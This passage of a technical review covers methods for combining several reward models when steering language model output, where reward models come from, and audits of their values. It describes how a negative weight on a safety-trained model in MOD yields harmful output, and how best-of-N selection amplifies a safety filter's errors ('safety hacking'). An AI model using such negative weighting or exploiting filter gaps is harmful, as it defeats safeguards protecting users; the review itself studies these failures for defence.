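which is the target for the weighted sum of rewards. MOD is therefore a weighted sum in another form. The identity holds for whole responses, and choosing token by token only approximates it. It also assumes the same β for every model. A model trained with a smaller β has moved further from the base model, so it has more influence at the same weight, and the scale problem returns.

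Shi and colleagues tuned LLaMA2-7B separately for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. With equal weights, MOD achieved a 12.8% higher overall reward than Rewarded Soups, a method that averages the models' parameters, though this percentage is hard to interpret because the reward has no fixed zero. Retraining a model for each combination of weights balanced harmlessness and humour better than MOD did, but takes far more computation. In another test, they combined three existing models: CodeTÜLU for programming, TÜLU-HH for safety and TÜLU-Ultra for general quality. All figures in the table are percentages, and lower is better for toxic output.

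| Model or mixture | Reasoning (BBH) | Mathematics (GSM) | Toxic output (Toxigen) | Programming (Codex@1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeTÜLU, 7B | 49.1 | 33.0 | 5.0 | 41.7 |
| TÜLU-HH, 13B | 48.3 | 45.5 | 0 | 26.2 |
| TÜLU-Ultra, 13B | 49.4 | 49.5 | 1.1 | 27.4 |
| Mixture, weights 0.33 / 0.33 / 0.34 | 55.7 | 48.5 | 0.01 | 22.0 |
| Mixture, weights 0.75 / 0.10 / 0.15 | 53.0 | 44.0 | 0.58 | 45.1 |

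Both mixtures were better at reasoning than any single model. The equal mixture was worse at programming than all three of its members, but the mixture dominated by CodeTÜLU was better than all three. A mixture can therefore perform better or worse than all of its members, so a builder has to test each setting of the weights.

MOD needs next-token probabilities, a shared tokenizer and enough memory for every model, although the models can differ in size. The formula accepts negative weights. With weights of 5 for helpfulness and −4 for harmlessness, the mixture gave an enthusiastic answer to a question about arson. Anyone who can run a safety-trained model in such a mixture can therefore give it a negative weight to make the output more harmful.

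*Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (2026) starts with one token-level reward model per objective and a user's vector of weights. It treats combining them as a common-agency game, an economic model in which several parties try to influence one agent.

### Normalising scores within a set of candidates

Swiss-Knife, the system built by Karmakar and colleagues, removes differences in scale by normalising each criterion within the current set of candidates, which they call a batch. For candidate i and criterion k, the program computes

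z_k(i) = ( r_k(i) − mean_k ) / ( sd_k + ε ),

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the batch and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The weighted sum then uses z_k instead of r_k. A scoring model's offset and scale no longer matter, and equal weights give equal influence.

Giving every criterion equal influence is a mistake when the candidates don't meaningfully differ on one of them. For example, if a user asks for a pancake recipe and the system draws three harmless candidates, harmlessness gives no reason to prefer one over another.

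| Candidate | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Normalised helpfulness | Normalised harmlessness | Total at equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.970 | 1.00 | −0.58 | 0.21 |
| B | 2 | 0.973 | 0.00 | 1.15 | 0.58 |
| C | 1 | 0.970 | −1.00 | −0.58 | −0.79 |

B wins although A is clearly more helpful. Normalisation turns B's 0.003 lead in harmlessness, which may be pure noise, into a lead of 1.73, more than A's lead of 1.00 in helpfulness. With two candidates, the normalised scores are always 0.71 and −0.71, whatever the margin, so when two criteria favour different candidates, the criterion with the larger weight determines the winner.

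An extreme score has the opposite effect. If five candidates score 0.9 for harmlessness and a sixth scores 0.6, the normalised gap between them is 2.4. Adding a grossly harmful seventh candidate that scores −5 shrinks that gap to 0.14, which makes the mildly harmful sixth candidate look almost as good as the first five.

GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, uses the same division in training. It samples a group of responses to one prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) notes that rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 end up about the same size as rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) calculates that in a group of eight, a response one grading step above seven equal rivals gets a normalised score of 2.47, the same as a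 single correct answer among seven wrong ones. With Swiss-Knife's seven candidates, the score would be 2.27.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) models each reward as true quality plus noise and concludes that the division hurts when the noise is large compared with the real differences in quality. Removing it improved training with noisy, graded rewards and made little difference with sparse, noise-free ones. The diagnostic run in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* also improved faster and reached a higher peak without the division. These results come from training, but the arithmetic is the same when a system chooses among candidates.

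A simple remedy is to estimate each criterion's standard deviation once, over many prompts, and divide its scores by that fixed number. If the standard deviation is typically 0.2 for harmlessness and 1 for helpfulness, B's lead in harmlessness counts for only 0.015 and A wins. Each weight then reflects a criterion's average influence across prompts, and the criterion matters more on prompts where the candidates really differ on it. A builder who prefers per-batch normalisation can keep the denominator from falling below the score's noise level, which can be estimated by scoring paraphrases of the same response.

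### The Swiss-Knife experiment

Swiss-Knife combines normalisation with pairwise comparison. It builds a response in steps, and for each one:

1. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the drafter, writes seven versions of the next step.
2. Three scoring models score each draft. Each consists of Qwen2.5-7B, called the backbone, with a small set of extra weights that DPO has trained for one criterion. The score reflects how much more probable the draft is with those extra weights than without them.
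3. The program normalises the scores and adds them with the chosen weights.
4. Five rounds of pairwise matches give each draft an Elo rating, as in chess. Half of each match depends on the weighted scores and half on how probable the draft was under the drafter.
5. The program draws one draft at random, favouring those with high ratings and high weighted scores.

Karmakar and colleagues tested each method on 120 prompts, 40 each for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, under seven weightings: each criterion alone, each pair equally, and all three equally. A Qwen2.5-32B model graded the 840 responses per method on nine rubrics, and the researchers grouped the results into scores for quality, safety and honesty. F1 is the harmonic mean of these three scores, so it is low if any one of them is low.

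| Method | Quality | Safety | Honesty | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss-Knife | 0.800 | 0.964 | 0.677 | 0.797 |
| Backbone without steering | 0.696 | 0.975 | 0.651 | 0.750 |
| Best-of-7 | 0.674 | 0.977 | 0.651 | 0.742 |
| Rewarded Soups | 0.650 | 0.964 | 0.602 | 0.708 |
| ARGS | 0.607 | 0.972 | 0.586 | 0.685 |
| MOD | 0.348 | 0.991 | 0.410 | 0.474 |
| Swiss-Knife without normalisation (60 prompts) | 0.596 | 0.971 | 0.414 | 0.586 |

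Swiss-Knife led the unsteered backbone by 0.048, a margin far too large to be chance, and had the highest F1 in all seven settings. It refused 27.5% of prompts, slightly fewer than the backbone's 29.9%. MOD had the highest safety score but refused two-thirds of all prompts.

Swiss-Knife's lead may not come from steering, however. The 3B drafter wrote all of its text, while the unsteered text came from the 7B backbone, which had different fine-tuning. The comparison doesn't include a run of the drafter alone. The other four steering methods scored below the unsteered backbone, so the scoring models may have helped little.

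The random draw in step 5 also weakens the steering, because the program divides the normalised ratings and scores by a temperature of 8, which brings the drafts' chances closer to equal. If the ratings and scores agree and have a typical spread, the best of seven drafts has about a 23% chance of being selected and the worst about 8%, compared with 14% each in an even draw.

Changing the weights had little visible effect. Across the 21 combinations of setting and criterion, the correlation between requested weight and achieved score was 0.21, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.36). Putting all the weight on honesty produced an honesty score of 0.649, lower than the 0.680 from putting all of it on harmlessness. F1 varied by 0.028 across the seven settings, about as much as it did for the unsteered backbone (0.030), which doesn't use the weights. Seven settings are too few to rule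 out a modest effect, but these results are no reason to expect that raising a weight will raise the corresponding quality.

Karmakar and colleagues also ran Swiss-Knife without normalisation on half the prompts. In paired comparisons, F1 fell from 0.741 to 0.524. Honesty fell by 0.246 and quality by 0.196, while safety hardly changed. They take this to confirm the scale problem, since honesty had the smallest spread and harmlessness the largest.

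Their results for individual settings suggest another cause. When one criterion has all the weight, the others have no influence, yet F1 still fell by 0.17 to 0.23, almost as much as the 0.20 to 0.25 in mixed settings. With all the weight on honesty, the honesty score fell from 0.649 to 0.396. Karmakar and colleagues acknowledge that the test removed normalisation everywhere, including in the final draw, where the tournament ratings then outweighed the direct scores by 524 to 1. This imbalance probably caused most of the decline. The unequal shares of influence are still soundly calculated from measured spreads, but the test doesn't show how much they harm the output.

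Swiss-Knife can replace a scoring model in 0.05 milliseconds, but it generates text slowly. It produced 2.13 tokens a second, compared with 24.5 for the unsteered backbone, 8.08 for MOD and 4.05 for ARGS. At that speed, a 500-token answer takes nearly four minutes, while the unsteered backbone needs about 20 seconds. With a single scoring model, Swiss-Knife reached 4.83 tokens a second.

### Pairwise comparison and the robustness theorem

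Pairwise rules rate a candidate by how it compares with each rival. In the general form that Karmakar and colleagues study, candidate i has a combined score μ_i and an uncertainty σ_i, and its rating is

R_i = Σ_{j≠i} g( (μ_i − μ_j) / s(σ_i, σ_j) ),

where g is an increasing function, such as one that converts a lead into a probability of winning, and s combines the two uncertainties.

The paper's robustness theorem concerns a bias that shifts each score by at most δ. If a system always picks the highest-scoring candidate and δ is more than half the gap between the top two scores, the bias can change which candidate it picks. If the system instead samples candidates with probability proportional to exp(R_i/T), the selection probabilities change by at most an amount proportional to δ/T. The paper concludes that pairwise comparison protects against reward hacking.

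The two rules that the theorem compares differ in more than the use of pairs. When all uncertainties are equal, s is a constant. If μ_i is greater than μ_k, then i wins its comparison with k, and i has a larger lead or a smaller deficit than k against every other candidate. R_i is therefore greater than R_k. The pairwise ratings thus rank candidates exactly as the raw scores do, and choosing the highest rating is just as sensitive to bias as choosing the highest score.

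The stability comes from sampling instead of maximising. A step in the theorem's proof shows that the selection probabilities change by at most δ/T under soft best-of-N, which draws candidates with probability proportional to exp(μ_i/T) and makes no pairwise comparisons. But sampling sometimes returns lower-scoring candidates, even when the scores contain no bias. The theorem also applies to the scores as they enter the comparison, whereas Swiss-Knife normalises them first, which can magnify a small bias when candidates score nearly the same.

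Pairwise comparison can produce a different ranking from the scores alone when uncertainties differ. Suppose A scores 2.0 with uncertainty 3, B scores 1.5 with uncertainty 0.5, and C scores 0 with uncertainty 0.5. If g gives the probability of winning under normally distributed errors, B has 1.42 expected wins, A has 1.31 and C has 0.27. B ranks above A despite its lower score because A's score is much more uncertain.

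This helps only if the uncertainties predict the scoring model's errors. Swiss-Knife's uncertainties, which measure how concentrated the scoring model's next-token predictions are, evidently don't. In a test on 125 harmlessness prompts, randomly reassigning them among the candidates made no significant difference. In another test on the same prompts, pairwise comparison reduced judged toxicity from 0.089 to 0.047, but the version it was tested against also left the direct scores out of the final draw, so the pairwise rule may not have caused the reduction.

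### A limit on the average cost

All the rules so far require someone to set weights. Chittepu and colleagues derive the weight from a limit in Lagrangian Reward Augmentation, or LARA. They train a reward model r for helpfulness and a cost model c for harmfulness, then maximise average reward minus the usual KL penalty, on condition that the average cost is at most τ. A Lagrange multiplier λ turns this into a search for responses with a high value of

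r(x,y) − λ·c(x,y).

This is again a weighted sum, where λ is the number of reward points the system gives up to avoid one point of cost. Since the data determine λ, the scale problem disappears. Doubling every cost score and the limit τ halves λ and leaves the system's choices unchanged.

To find λ, the program draws 20 responses to each of 2,000 prompts and scores them for reward and cost. For a trial λ, it weights each response to a prompt by exp((r − λc)/β), rescales the weights to sum to one, and averages the cost over all prompts. Raising λ never raises this average, so a binary search finds the λ at which the average equals τ. Chittepu and colleagues repeat the search on 10,000 resampled versions of the data and use the 97.5th percentile as a safety margin. After scoring, the whole calculation takes about two minutes.

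Their results for Llama-3.2-3B with best-of-20 show how λ rises as the limit tightens. Costs can be negative, since their zero point is arbitrary.

| Limit on average cost | λ | Measured average cost |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | no solution | – |

Near a cost of −4.50, the system gives up 17 points of reward for each one-point reduction in cost, and no λ reaches −5.00. A deployer can use such a table to find a limit that the base model can meet without losing most of its helpfulness. The calculation assumes that the system samples from the tilted distribution. For best-of-N, measured costs closely matched the calculation, falling slightly below the limit, but for token-level methods λ is only a rough guide.

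The limit applies to the average cost, not to the cost of each response. If 99 responses have a cost of −5 and one has a cost of 50, the average is −4.45, which meets a limit of −4. Harmless answers to ordinary prompts can therefore offset a dangerous answer to a different prompt.

The evidence that users would notice the difference is mixed. Separate reward and cost models showed the expected trade-off, but GPT-4o-mini, used as a judge, gave best-of-20 almost the same helpfulness and harmlessness ratings whether λ was 0, 0.6 or 2. Chittepu and colleagues argue that the judge merges the two qualities, because its ratings for them had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the separate models. That is plausible, but the separate models may share biases with the ones that steered the output. Human ratings would help decide between these explanations.

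### Hard filters and safety hacking

In constrained best-of-N, a stricter design, the system draws N responses, discards any that a safety model rejects, and returns the remaining one with the highest reward. If none passes, it gives a fixed reply or declines to answer.

The safety filter sometimes passes unsafe responses, and choosing by reward can favor them. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) defines safety hacking as returning a response that passes the safety model but is unsafe.

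Suppose 0.5% of the base model's responses are unsafe yet pass the filter. By the same formula as for rare good answers, the chance that N draws include at least one of them is 8% at N = 16, 39% at N = 100 and 92% at N = 500. How often the system returns one depends on the reward model as well as the filter's error rate. If the reward model scores these responses above every safe one, the system returns one whenever it is available, so these percentages are also the rates of safety hacking. If all candidates pass the filter and the reward is unrelated to safety, the system returns an unsafe response 0.5% of the time at any N.

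More generally, the result depends on which group supplies the highest rewards. Wachi and colleagues simulated a case in which 39% of candidates were safe and passed the filter, 1% were unsafe and passed, and the filter correctly rejected the rest. The unsafe candidates that passed had lower true quality than the safe ones, but their rewards had five times as much noise. The share of returned responses that were unsafe rose from 2.3% at N = 1 to 99.96% at N = 8,192.

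They then drew 256 responses from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to each of 714 harmful test prompts, filtered them with Llama Guard 3, and used the HarmBench classifier to decide which were really unsafe.

| Reward model | Unsafe responses returned, N = 1 | Unsafe responses returned, N = 256 | Share with no safe candidate left | Share where an unsafe one outscored the safe ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver | 9.1% | 13.4% | 1.6% | 11.7% |
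| Skywork | 9.1% | 6.8% | 1.6% | 5.3% |

The last two columns divide the N = 256 rate by cause. The candidates and the filter were the same in both rows, so replacing only the reward model reversed the trend. The rates depend on the HarmBench classifier, which also makes mistakes, and on prompts chosen to elicit harm, so they don't predict the rate in ordinary use.

One remedy is to limit how far selection can favour any candidate. Wachi and colleagues apply the pessimistic rule of Huang and colleagues to the responses that pass the filter. If κ is the unsafe share among these responses and C is the coverage coefficient of the final selection relative to them, the chance of returning an unsafe response is at most

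κ + √( (C − 1)·κ·(1 − κ) ).

With κ = 0.5% and C = 2, the bound is 7.6% for every N. This guarantee limits the damage but doesn't remove unsafe responses from the pool, and the pessimistic rule doesn't always do better than simple maximisation. With Skywork at N = 256, it returned unsafe responses 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for simple maximisation.

A builder should test the filter and the reward model together. The most informative responses to check are those that pass the filter and have the highest rewards at the intended number of samples, N, because the system will return them. If unsafe responses are more common among these than among all responses that pass, the reward model is amplifying the filter's errors. The builder can then use a different reward model, a smaller N or a stricter filter.

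### Matching the rule to the criterion

A weighted sum suits qualities that can compensate for one another, such as brevity, detail and warmth. Developers should divide each score by a fixed estimate of its spread and check that changing a weight changes the output. MOD suits developers who already have separately trained models with the same tokenizer and would otherwise have to train scoring models. Pairwise comparison is worth the extra complexity when the scoring model judges two responses side by side, or when its uncertainty estimates have been shown to predict its errors.

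A limit on the average level of a fault across responses suits faults that are tolerable in small amounts but add up, such as mild rudeness or unnecessary refusals. Faults that no amount of helpfulness can excuse, such as revealing personal data, are better handled by a hard filter. The filter needs a score with a meaningful threshold, such as that of a classifier trained on labelled examples, and a fallback reply for when no candidate passes. If each candidate independently has a 40% chance of passing, all four candidates in a set of four will fail 13% of the time. A filter for severe faults can also be combined with a weighted sum that ranks the candidates that pass.

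Any weighted sum lets a high score on one criterion make up for a low score on another. Suppose one candidate scores 10 for helpfulness and −6 for harmlessness, and another scores 2 and 1. With weights of 0.5 each, the totals are 2.0 and 1.5, so the harmful candidate wins. Raising the harmlessness weight to 0.6 and lowering the helpfulness weight to 0.4 reverses the result, but an equally harmful candidate with a helpfulness score of 13 would still win. A hard limit that requires a harmlessness score of at least 0 rejects both harmful candidates, however helpful, as long as the safety model scores them correctly.

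## Where scoring models come from

Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models and datasets, offers well over a hundred reward models, so a deployer rarely has to train one. A deployer who downloads a model accepts its supplier's decisions about what makes a response good. The documentation explains some of these decisions, but others are not recorded anywhere.

### From pretrained model to release

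In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe in detail how their company, Skywork AI, makes reward models. The company released eight models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, trained on 26 million pairs of responses.

The supplier first chooses a pretrained model. Liu and colleagues used small Llama and Qwen3 models. They ruled out larger models, which make better reward models, because of the cost of training and the difficulty of deployment. The reward model inherits licence terms and some values from the pretrained model, so later users need to know which one the supplier chose. They can usually find its name in the model card, the description published alongside a model.

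Liu and colleagues took their prompts and responses from more than 40 public sources, gathering 40 million pairs. Language models wrote at least some of the text in over 99% of the pairs, and more than 95% are in English. Requests for information make up 40% of the prompts and programming 33%, while creative writing accounts for 4% and role play for 0.4%. A deployer building a tool for novelists can see from these figures that the reward model has had little relevant training.

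Annotation had two stages. In the first, language models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a guideline for judging each pair. Human annotators checked the guidelines for the pairs they labelled, then applied them. They could consult search engines and chatbots but had to make the final judgement themselves. Language models then labelled similar pairs, using the human-labelled ones as examples. The first stage covered fewer than a million pairs.

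In the second stage, a program selected pairs without human review. It kept a pair if the original label agreed with a reward model trained on the human-verified data, and also with either a group of language models or the best reward model from the first stage. This stage produced about 25 million of the 26 million training pairs.

The small human contribution still made a large difference. In a test on one round of the first stage, filtering extra pairs with language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while filtering them with human annotators raised it by 2.3. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, their labels added 0.4 points. The gain rose to 1.1 points when they also had the guidelines, and to 3.2 when they had search engines and chatbots as well. A "human" label in this dataset therefore records how well a response met criteria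 that a language model had drafted. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this makes labels more consistent but may leave out minority preferences.

They also trained an experimental model on additional pairs from the 14 million they had discarded, with the preferred and rejected responses swapped. It averaged 88.6 on seven benchmarks, compared with 85.8 for the same model without those pairs. The swap evidently brought the training data closer to the benchmarks' criteria for a good response. But someone with only the finished model can't tell which judgements the supplier reversed.

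The supplier also decides how to train the model. Liu and colleagues trained the Skywork models with the standard Bradley–Terry loss and published their settings. For a deployer, the most important setting is often the maximum text length. The Skywork models were trained on texts of up to 16,000 tokens, while NVIDIA gives a limit of 4,096 tokens for its Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward.

Suppliers then choose which benchmark results to report. The first standard test, *RewardBench*, checks whether a model scores the better of two responses higher in chat, reasoning and safety. Its prompts soon appeared in training data. Skywork removed 4,957 overlapping pairs from the dataset for its earlier models and retrained the models. The score of its 8-billion-parameter model rose from 92.5 to 93.1, so the overlap had not visibly inflated the first result. More seriously, Liu and colleagues found that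 a rise from about 80 to over 90 on RewardBench did not consistently improve results on newer benchmarks. *RewardBench 2* (Malik and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test with new human prompts, and scores on it correlate strongly with performance in best-of-N.

Finally, the supplier publishes the model with a name, a model card and a licence. *Learning From the Best* (2026) compared 66,909 models on Hugging Face and found that documentation was the most consistent difference between popular and unpopular ones. Software that selects models may rely less on documentation. For example, *RLAR* (2026) uses an agent that searches for reward models by itself, and instructs it to recognise them by words such as "Reward" or "RM" in the name.

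### Values that the candidates can reveal

A reward model can learn about a value from a preference pair only if the two responses differ on that value. Suppose a user writes about a bereavement and both responses offer secular comfort. A religious annotator can pick one, but the model can't learn anything about faith from that choice.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) studied how often this happens. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person chose one of four responses to each of 20 everyday prompts. Two of the responses expressed opposite values, one was balanced, and one was the default answer of a Llama model. The main analysis used two dimensions from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values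 to secular and rational ones, and the other from economic and physical security to individual self-expression.

People's choices varied widely along both dimensions in every country. The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models. In English, nearly all the answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and their range covered only 41% of the participants' positions. This analysis excluded cases where people chose the default Llama answer, so it may overstate the mismatch.

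Most preference datasets draw their candidates independently from one or more models. Among sets of four candidates drawn this way from a single model, only 15% included at least one that expressed traditional values, and 30% included at least one that emphasised security. Raising the temperature did not reliably help, because more random wording does not necessarily express different values.

Zhang and colleagues' remedy is negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of response makes similar responses less likely. They implemented this by asking one model to write "four responses that represent diverse values" in a single output. The two figures rose to 60% and 53%, although the prompt did not name either dimension.

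A training experiment used prompts from PRISM, an earlier dataset from 1,500 annotators. When the candidates were sampled independently, fine-tuning a model towards one of the four values hardly changed its answers, even when 21 different models wrote the candidates. With negatively correlated candidates from one model, the fine-tuned model expressed the chosen value better than the original in about 70% to 90% of comparisons. A GPT-4o judge supplied the preferences and graded the results, so the experiment shows that the values became learnable, but not how accurately a model would learn real people's preferences.

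The researchers then built the Community Alignment dataset, first released in 2025. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators, who were not in the survey but come from the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are not in English. For each opening prompt, a model wrote three candidate responses together, and the fourth was a default Llama response. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so later users can see where annotators disagreed. HH-RLHF, the older Anthropic dataset used in several experiments described above, does not show which of its 115 annotators made each choice.

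The full dataset is not a representative sample of the five countries, but subsets covering 2,215 of the annotators are balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. Even with varied data, a single Bradley–Terry model trained on all the comparisons learns one compromise between annotators who disagree. To preserve their differences, a developer has to train separate models for different groups or give the model information about the annotator.

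### Kinds of scoring model

| Kind | Needed to make one | What it can score | How to change its criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | many labelled pairs or ratings | finished responses, and fragments less reliably | retrain it, or reweight its separate scores if it has them |
| Rubric-reading model | judgements with rubrics and explanations | one response or a pair | rewrite the rubric |
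| Log-ratio scorer | a tuned model and its untuned copy | any text, token by token | tune a model on different preferences |
| Personal model | shared scores and one person's choices | whatever the shared scorers can score | collect more choices or edit the person's weights |

Most Skywork models return a single number that mixes everything the training data rewarded. ArmoRM also returns a single number, but it first predicts 19 separate scores for qualities such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A small additional network then weights each score according to the prompt (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026, *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*). A deployer can inspect the 19 scores and replace those weights with fixed ones, but adding a twentieth quality requires new ratings and more training. Smaller corrections don't require full retraining. For example, *BiasReducer* (2026)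 reduces a reward model's biases by changing only its final layer.

R3, which Anugraha, Tang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *R3*, reads its criteria at run time. Its input is a task, a response or pair of responses, and a written rubric. It writes out its reasoning and then gives a grade from 1 to 5, a choice between two responses, or a verdict of true or false. The researchers made the training data in five steps:

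1. They collected over four million public examples from 45 sources and selected 20,000 varied ones.
2. Where an example had no rubric, they used a template or had GPT-4.1 mini write one.
3. The language model DeepSeek-R1 judged each example and explained its reasoning.
4. They discarded examples where its judgement differed from the existing label, which left about 14,000.
5. For a smaller set, they also removed examples that a small model judged correctly five times out of five, which left about 4,000.

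A deployer can use a safety policy as the rubric and ask for a true-or-false verdict, which turns the model into a safety classifier. If the policy changes, the deployer edits the rubric and retests the classifier but doesn't need to retrain it. The deployer controls the rubric's wording but not how the model interprets it, which depends partly on what the model learned from DeepSeek-R1's judgements.

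Rubric-reading models are awkward to use for steering. Because R3 writes an explanation before each grade, it is much slower than a scalar model and impractical for scoring every token. It also has only five grades, so at least four of any 16 candidates must share a grade, and the builder needs a way to break ties, such as pairwise comparison or a scalar model's score.

Log-ratio scorers follow from the formula for the reward-tilted distribution. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

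r(x,y) = β · log( π_tuned(y|x) / π_untuned(y|x) ) + a constant for the prompt.

TreeBoN and Swiss-Knife both use scores of this kind. Anyone who can run both models can compute them, but outsiders can't if the supplier publishes only the tuned model. Because of the unknown constant, these scores are no better suited to a fixed safety threshold than those of an ordinary reward model.

A model fitted to one person has to work with very little data. The median Community Alignment annotator made 67 comparisons, whereas Gao and colleagues' reward models were barely better than chance with fewer than about 2,000. A practical design therefore keeps a set of shared scores r_k and learns only the person's weights w_k on them:

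P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( Σ_k w_k · [r_k(x,y₁) − r_k(x,y₂)] ).

ArmoRM has 19 scores, so 67 comparisons provide only three or four per weight. It's safer to start from the average person's weights and move away from them only when an individual's choices give clear evidence for doing so. The individual can also read and correct the weights. However, if someone cares about a quality that none of the shared scores measures, no set of weights will capture it.

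### Openness since 2023

In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023), Lambert, Gilbert and Zick observed that reward models received almost no scrutiny, although the chatbots trained with them received a lot. Few reward models were public, and developers published little about how they had trained or evaluated them. Outsiders could attack a closed chatbot through its interface, but they had no such access to a private reward model, even though its developer might reuse it to train the next chatbot.

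According to the paper, a supplier should be able to say how the pretrained model affects the scores, who the annotators are, whether they follow their instructions or their own values, and whether disagreement between them is noise or information. The paper recommends testing reward models with harmful and neutral texts, and telling users which preferences a model is meant to reflect.

Since then, the biggest improvement has been in access to model weights and test results. By mid-2025, the RewardBench leaderboard listed 166 reward models, most with public weights. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RewardBench 2* page offers results for 188 models on each of 1,824 test items, so a deployer can see which questions a model got wrong. The research institute Ai2 released 70 reward models from the development of that benchmark, according to its *Model Card for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2*.

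Training data is only partly open. Anyone can download the 80,000 pairs behind the earlier Skywork models, but the InternLM2 reward models were trained on 2.4 million pairs that their developers have not published. It's unclear whether Skywork will release the 40 million pairs it collected for its newer models. A reader asked about this on the *Skywork-Reward-V2* page on Hugging Face, but no reply is visible. Outsiders also can't test the internal scoring model that Anthropic used for Claude Sonnet 4.5's "high compute" result.

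Even public data can have conflicting descriptions. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026), which trains a newer kind of reward model on the 80,000 Skywork pairs, describes the pairs' sources as filtered by rules and verified by people. Liu and colleagues, whose company released the pairs, describe the data behind the earlier Skywork models and their derivatives as mainly unfiltered human preferences and automatically curated synthetic data. A deployer who needs to know how much of the data people checked should consult the supplier's account and read a sample of the pairs.

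### Widely used open reward models

Download counts only roughly indicate how much a model is used, since one automated test can download a model many times and one download can serve many users. Ghazaryan and Dönmez recorded 30-day totals on 27 July 2026. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 and ArmoRM were the most downloaded dedicated reward models in their pool of 27, which does not appear to include the Skywork-Reward-V2 series. The table adds three other models with informative documentation, so it is not a complete ranking.

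| Model | Preference data | Licence | Documentation | Downloads in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 80,000 public pairs | none in the card's metadata; base model under the Llama 3.1 licence | card, report, dataset | 77,305 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 | pooled public preferences, plus ratings of separate qualities | Llama 3 | card, report, code | 42,101 |
| OpenAssistant reward-model-deberta-v3-large-v2 | four named datasets, including HH-RLHF | MIT | card | 18,792 (undated) |
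| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | HelpSteer2 | Llama 3 terms | card, dataset | no figure |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 (Ai2) | Tülu 3 preference mixture and the Skywork pairs | Llama 3.1 | card, datasets, related models | no figure |

The most downloaded models are not the strongest. On Liu and colleagues' seven benchmarks, the older Skywork model averaged 69.1 and ArmoRM 67.4. The smallest Skywork-Reward-V2 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, averaged 70.9, and the standard 8-billion-parameter version averaged 85.8. OpenAssistant's *reward-model-deberta-v3-large-v2* (2023) has the most permissive licence in the table but is the oldest.

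A deployer has to check the licences of both the pretrained model and the data. NVIDIA's *New Reward Model Helps Improve LLM Alignment with Human Preferences* reports that the company trained its model only on HelpSteer2, which anyone may reuse with attribution. The model still comes with Meta's Llama terms, including an acceptable-use policy. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that models with unrestricted licences account for a shrinking share of downloads on Hugging Face, mainly because models with acceptable-use policies are replacing them.

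The table also shows how closely related these models can be. Ai2's model and INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, which has one of the highest RewardBench scores, were both trained partly on the Skywork pairs. In mid-2025, Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench shared a base model or had very similar training data. Before using one of these models as an independent judge of output steered by another, a builder should trace both models' pretrained models and datasets through the model cards.

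## Auditing a scoring model's values and integrity

A deployer has to score text with a reward model to find out what it favours, because documentation alone doesn't show this. Researchers have developed several tests for this, and most need only the scores, so anyone who can run the model can repeat them.

### Scoring every one-word answer

A language model's vocabulary is finite, so a program can score every possible answer that is one token long. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, call this exhaustive token search. They applied it to ten open reward models, nine of them from the top twenty on RewardBench. The procedure has four steps:

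1. Write a question that calls for a value judgement and a very short answer. Their main one was "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"
2. Score each token in the vocabulary as the complete response. The Gemma 2 vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens and the Llama 3 vocabulary about 128,000.
3. Sort the tokens by score and read both ends of the list.
4. Repeat with the question reworded, and with it reversed to ask for the worst thing ever.

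Two of the models came from the same developer's GRM series but were built on different pretrained models. The Gemma-based one gave its highest scores to "love", "felicity" and "wonder". The Llama-based one put "freedom" first and also ranked "opportunity" and "discovery" highly. The Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores mostly to slurs and words for violence, while the Llama-based model gave its lowest mostly to fragments of code.

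Some words for groups of people also scored near the bottom. In the Llama-based model, "homosexuals" had the second-lowest score in the vocabulary. When the researchers searched for slightly longer answers, "Jews" appeared in the lowest-scoring answers to both the "greatest" and the "worst" question, so the model seems to penalise any mention of the group. Christian and colleagues suspect that harmlessness training causes this, because identity terms appear disproportionately in the rejected responses. A system steered by such a model could avoid even useful responses that mention these groups.

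They also compared the scores with choices on EloEverything, a website where visitors pick the better of two things that have Wikipedia pages. The site had collected 1.8 million choices from 12,515 users. The models' rankings had an average correlation of 0.29 with people's and 0.55 with one another's, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. People ranked "Black people" about 200th of some 7,500 items, while the models' average rank for it was about 6,600th. The site's visitors are not a representative sample, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

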